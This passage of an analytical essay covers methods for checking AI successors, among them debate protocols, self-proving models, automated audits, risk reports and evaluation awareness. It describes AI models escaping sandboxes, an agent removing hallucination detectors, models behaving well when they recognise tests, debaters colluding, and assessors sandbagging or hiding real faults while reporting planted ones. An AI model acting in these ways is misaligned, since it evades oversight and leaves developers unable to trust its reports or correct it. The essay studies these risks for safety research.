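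The verifier could try all four settings of two switches, but 80 switches have 2^80 settings. The test still takes only 80 rounds. Real versions use more complicated expressions and a larger range of random numbers. The method is called the sumcheck protocol, and *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) verifies it in Isabelle/HOL.

A network's calculation consists of simple operations on bits, so one can translate "this input makes the network unsafe" into an expression of the same kind. An interactive proof can then convince a verifier that a network has no unsafe input, even if no short written proof exists. As *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) notes, the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount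 of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A grandmaster program could therefore prove to a weak player that it has a winning strategy, without the player having to follow the strategy.

A verifier can do even more if it questions two provers that cannot communicate with each other. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that it can then check a calculation of T steps in time that grows only as a power of log T, plus the time to read the input. For a calculation of 10^18 steps, log T is about 60.

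The prover has to do most of the computation. In the example with 80 switches, it may have to work through all 2^80 settings, which few successors could do. An interactive proof is useful in practice only if the honest prover doesn't have to do much more work than it takes to solve the problem. Researchers call such proofs doubly efficient because both the prover and the verifier are fast enough.

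### Debate with a human judge

Interactive proofs require a precise claim, but some questions, such as whether a contract is fair, depend on human judgement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of such questions in front of a human judge. Their analysis assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, drop that assumption. They treat the answer as the result of a long calculation in which some steps ask for a human's opinion. In the simplest version:

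1. The first debater writes out every step of the calculation.
2. The second debater names a step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone and decides the debate on it.

An honest first debater does little more work than finding the answer would take. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the calculation is, so a person could supervise the drafting of a whole contract by reading a few sentences. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras extend the method to judges who do not always answer the same question the same way, and formalise their main theorem for that case in Lean.

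The method works only if the honest debater can find the mistake, and a dishonest debater may be able to present an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when the number is really the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. If only the smaller prime lies within the ranges, 99 of these claims are true and one is false. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and finding the right range may take too long on any computer. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it will be wrong 99% of the time.

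In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same three researchers, the second debater estimates how likely each claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. The first debater then has to show that one of these estimates is too high or too low. In the example, the second debater could give each claim a 99% chance of being true. If the first debater doesn't know where the factor is either, it cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong, so hiding the flaw no longer helps it win.

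With this change, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only under certain stability assumptions, which roughly require that small errors in the estimates don't change the final answer. This is reasonable when an argument rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but less so for a long chain of reasoning in which one wrong step spoils the conclusion. The two debaters therefore need about equal computing power, but the judge can be much weaker than both.

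Debate also needs an opponent that tries to win. Two copies of the same successor might cooperate to mislead the judge, much as Critch's FairBots cooperate after reading each other's code. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the opponent by developing doubly efficient proofs with a single prover for calculations that can draw on human judgements. If the judge can question one successor effectively, collusion between two is no longer a concern.

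### Models that prove their own answers

A designer can also train a model to supply a proof with each answer. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum propose this in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They start from a fixed verifier and train the model to produce proofs that the verifier accepts.

For example, suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, and gives the equation 53 = 212 − 159 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. For larger numbers, the proof may need multiples of each, but checking it still takes only a little arithmetic.

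Training affects only how often the model gives an answer it can prove. As in the suggester-verifier design, the guarantee comes from the verifier, so it covers each accepted answer even if the model has a backdoor. A test score measures only how often a model is right, so it can't guarantee any particular answer. The parent still needs a verifier for the question it asks.

Equal computing power is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for checking a successor. An inspector as powerful as the trainer can miss a backdoor, and a verifier limited to basic arithmetic can check a greatest common divisor. A parent with limited resources would gain more from asking the successor's designers for a network that is easy to verify, or for answers that come with proofs, than from trying to match the successor's computing power.

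## AI models that help assess their own successors

A successor that attaches a proof to every answer may still pursue the wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's theorem-proving agents cannot have this problem, because their designer writes the goal G into the successor's program. The parent can read G there and only has to check whether the successor reasons soundly about it. Nobody can read a trained neural network's goal from its program, so AI companies test each new model for signs of unwanted goals. By 2026 they were using AI models for some of this testing.

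### Sound reasoning and the right goal

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) describes an AI that researchers trained to open chests in a virtual environment. Each key opened one chest, and the training rewarded the AI only for opening chests. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was the best strategy. The researchers then put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

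Suppose a successor has learned to value keys in this way but reasons perfectly. Given 10 chests and 20 keys, it proves which route past all 20 keys is shortest and takes it. All its theorems are true, but it has the wrong goal. A second successor wants to open chests, as its makers intended, but believes each key opens two, so it collects five keys and opens only five chests.

A soundness proof would rule out the second successor's mistake but not the first's. It would show that whenever the successor concludes "this act serves my goal", the conclusion is true, and the proof would work the same way whether the goal was about chests or keys. Knowing that the second successor has the right goal would not reveal its false belief about keys. So even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would not settle whether a successor is aligned. The obstacle also gives no reason to think that people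 cannot gather evidence about a successor's goals.

### Models as auditors, reviewers and researchers

Anthropic examines its Claude models with an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, describes these steps:

1. People write about 1,150 descriptions of situations in which a model might misbehave.
2. An investigator model uses them to run 2,300 sessions with the new model. It plays the user, invents the results of any tools the new model tries to use, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else.
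3. A separate judge model scores the new model's behaviour on about 30 scales, which cover safety, honesty and character, among other things.

Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on this audit. An investigator that can change its approach will probably find more problems than a fixed list of questions would, but 2,300 sessions can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one session in 10,000, the audit has only about a 20% chance of including a case. People wrote the audit's situations to provoke misbehaviour, which should improve those odds, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour they thought of.

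Claude also reviews Anthropic's conclusions. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, which reports the tests done before release, includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review, about two pages long, of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

A favourable review of a successor by Claude would do little to reassure someone who doubted Claude, because a misaligned Claude could also write one. A theory's proof of its own consistency has the same weakness, since an inconsistent theory can also prove itself consistent. A specific criticism of the successor is more useful, because people can check it no matter who wrote it.

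Models also do some of the research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to correct misbehaviour in models, had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. These were known problems, so the result gives less information about problems that nobody has found. A lower failure rate on a test can also mean that the test has stopped working, as happened when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that detected hallucination. People therefore need to check such results with tests that the agents could not see or change.

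### The argument behind a "low" rating

Anthropic's Risk Report combines the results of audits with other evidence in an argument with eight main claims. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about is very unlikely. The report supports the second claim in four ways:

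- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial
- the particular processes that Anthropic used to train the current models
- the alignment assessment of those models.

Each of these four alone makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make it "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. They may not be, because a type of misalignment that the tests cannot detect could also have been present in the earlier models.

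In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again rated the risk low. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), three outside organisations tested the underlying model before release: the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

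The Mythos 5.2 system card presents its argument as a list of changes since earlier assessments. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the model's covert capabilities are stronger, but that Anthropic does not consider them strong enough to defeat the argument. The model's greater capability also weakens the support from the alignment assessment. Anthropic keeps its conclusion because it thinks the other evidence is more than sufficient.

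Thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that this format lets Anthropic dismiss one small change after another. The concern is reasonable, because the argument could weaken slightly in each of ten reports without anyone noticing that the total change was large. Anthropic could guard against this by periodically redoing the whole argument from scratch.

In September 2026 OpenAI called for developers to make safety cases before training the most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Before training, the developer has no successor to audit, so it could not use the fourth kind of support in Anthropic's report. It could still use the first three if it described the planned training process in enough detail. OpenAI's call concerns what developers should have to show, so it is not evidence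 that any particular model is safe.

Anthropic later delayed a training run for a similar reason. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company moved the start of its next model's pre-training, usually the first stage of building a model, from November 2026 to January 2027. Before starting, it wanted to protect its models' parameters better and raise its alignment standards. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had caused it.

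### Measuring how much the models contribute

The more work a model does on its successor, the less independent its assessment of that successor becomes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. If the ratings overstate Claude's role, the true share is lower. A bias that stayed the same from month to month would distort the increase less than it would distort the 26% figure.

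METR, an outside group, has examined the related question of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

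Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain. Employees told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Human reports can therefore be as unreliable as ratings by models.

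Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them.

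Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of its progress. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that internal measures did not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold either, estimating an acceleration of 1.88 times. Thezvi objects that when Anthropic refitted its estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more.

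The overall pace may well have doubled, but the threshold applies only to the acceleration due to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the overall pace has to reach 2.25 times the old one before AI's contribution alone doubles it. That is close to the top of Anthropic's confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. But the 80% figure is so uncertain that Anthropic had little reason to be confident.

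The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met the threshold after all, because of what it expected from future models. METR, an outside reviewer with access to private data, had also partly disagreed with the company about its earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the early warning threshold.

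### Models that notice the test

All these assessments rely on tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. The model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

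Anthropic may have trained the newer model to respect the sandbox. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. A task that is impossible without breaking the rules looks like a trap, so a suspicious model might stay in the sandbox for that reason. Opus 5.5 is some evidence against this second explanation, because it escaped almost as rarely (3.3%) while voicing less suspicion. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes it harder to predict how the 5.2 models will behave in real use.

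If a model can tell when it is being tested, tests can greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 15% of the others. Testers would see misbehaviour in 3% of all tests, but the rate in real use would be 15% if the model never thinks it is in a test. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the 3% estimate more precise.

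A model can also come to recognize tests more often during training. In one experimental OpenAI run in 2025, the rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. An investigator searching for high scores might see a newer version of such a model misbehave less and conclude that it was better aligned, when it had only become better at spotting tests.

Researchers can partly measure how awareness of evaluation affects a model's behaviour by interfering with its internal calculations. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing this awareness in that model modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. This is better evidence than counting remarks in which the model suspects a test, because it shows how the model behaves when it is less aware. However, the method may not remove all awareness, and a newer model could react more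 strongly. Anthropic's Risk Report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

More realistic tests would help, and an AI investigator can make many of them. But as investigators get better at faking emails and tool results, the models they test probably get better at spotting fakes. Anthropic therefore also monitors its models during training and reviews transcripts of their use inside the company. A model doing a real task may still suspect a test, but reviewers can see how it behaves in real use, which is what matters. However, they may find a harmful act only after the model has carried it out.

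### Graders from the same family

A model may favour models from its own family when it judges them. Anthropic tested this by asking Claude models to rate transcripts and, in some cases, telling them that Claude had written the transcript. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, this label changed the ratings given by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

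This suggests that the stronger judges do not rate a transcript much higher just because it is labelled as Claude's. But the test changes only the label, so it could miss another kind of bias. A judge could favour the style or opinions it shares with another Claude model without knowing who wrote the transcript, and would then give the same inflated rating under either label.

Shared blind spots are harder to find, because even a fair judge can miss a problem. Suppose three judges each miss 10% of the bad transcripts. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. If they learned the same mistaken idea of what is acceptable, they may all miss the same 10%, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The Lean project reduces this problem for proofs by encouraging people to write separate kernels. Using judges from different companies would be a similar precaution, although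 models trained on much of the same text may still share mistakes.

People can estimate how often an AI judge errs by reading a sample of transcripts themselves. If they read 300 that the judge approved and find nothing wrong, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approvals are mistaken. This works only for faults that people can recognise. They may miss a subtle flaw in code or a research plan, and they will miss such flaws more often as successors take on harder work.

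### Whether an AI would want to build its successor

Even an AI judge with no blind spots could give misleading verdicts if it had aims of its own. Salib argues that a capable AI would face the same alignment problem with a more powerful successor as people face with AI, and would therefore often choose not to build one. When he writes that an AI "fears" its successor, he means only that it acts as if it did.

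In his main example, people have trained an AI, AI1, to make paper clips, and AI1 considers building a better version, AI2:

- **Copying the reward.** AI1 could train AI2 with its own reward function. But if the function rewards each AI only for the paper clips it makes itself, AI2 becomes a competitor for metal.
- **Sharing the reward.** The two could share a single reward, so that neither gains at the other's expense. But AI1 may have learned to value bending metal, because that is how it earned its rewards in training. If AI2 discovers that casting is more efficient, it may learn to value casting instead. It makes more paper clips, but by AI1's standards it is a failure.
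- **Making exact copies.** If AI1's goal is that AI1 itself should bend as much metal as possible, each copy with the same goal is a rival.
- **Using faster hardware.** Salib considers this less risky, but thinks a large increase in speed could still change the AI's priorities.

AI1 could avoid the problem by putting its learned goal directly into AI2. To do this, it would have to find that goal among billions of parameters, which is also one of the main difficulties for people trying to align AI.

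An AI could still improve itself if it had not noticed the risk or had found a way to avoid it. Salib therefore considers the order in which AI systems acquire three abilities: improving themselves, recognising the risk, and aligning an improved version. They have a reason to stop improving themselves only if they recognise the risk before they can align an improved version, and that reason lasts until they have solved alignment.

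Salib thinks AIs will most likely learn to recognise the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. An AI that understands what an improved system is already knows most of what it needs to recognise the danger. Alignment should be harder than self-improvement because an aligned system is only one of many capable systems an AI could build. In a shorter version of the paper, Salib adds that most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

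The last condition matters a great deal. People decide when to train today's models, and METR's findings suggest that AI is already making that work much faster. This limits what Salib's argument can predict, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the models act mostly as assistants. If a company is going to train the successor anyway, an AI gains nothing by declining to help and may do better to take part, because it can then influence the result.

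Salib's argument also requires the AI to have a settled goal that it wants to protect. He argues that such goals will usually refer to the AI itself, because training rewards an AI for what it does, not for what others do. That is plausible for an AI that makes paper clips. But a model trained to complete whatever task people give it may have learned to value completing the task, and that task can be building a successor.

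Some improvements avoid most of the danger that a successor will become a rival. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own tools while the language model stayed the same, so no retraining altered whatever goals the model had learned. New tools might still make an agent behave differently, as faster hardware might, but its parent would have less reason to expect a rival.

An AI might also accept some risk. Christiano thinks a parent AI can estimate the value of a successor as it estimates anything else. Suppose AI1 expects to bend 100 tonnes of metal by itself, 10,000 tonnes with a successor that shares its goal, and none with a successor that does not. If those are its only choices, building the successor is better whenever the chance of a shared goal is above 1%. If AI1 can wait and work on alignment first, waiting may be better still, as Salib predicts. That depends on how much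 AI1 would lose by waiting, and competition with other AIs could make the loss large.

Salib replies that AIs could resist such competition together, since work in algorithmic game theory suggests that they can cooperate more easily than people. Critch's FairBots show how two programs might cooperate, but each has to read the other's code and prove what it will do. If AI1 cannot find its own goals among its parameters, other AIs will also have trouble finding them, and so will struggle to know whether AI1 will keep an agreement.

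His argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about an AI with firm goals and a free choice than as a forecast of what AI companies' models will do. It is still a good reason to be cautious about using those models as assessors. Openly refusing to help would alert the developers, so an AI that wanted to prevent or influence its successor could instead reject good designs, ignore certain faults or steer the training towards its own goals.

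Anthropic's Risk Report discusses a related danger, "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. Any single poor result would look like an ordinary mistake. Developers can look for this by planting known faults in the material they give an AI assessor and counting how many it reports. But the assessor may detect the test, report every planted fault and omit the real ones.
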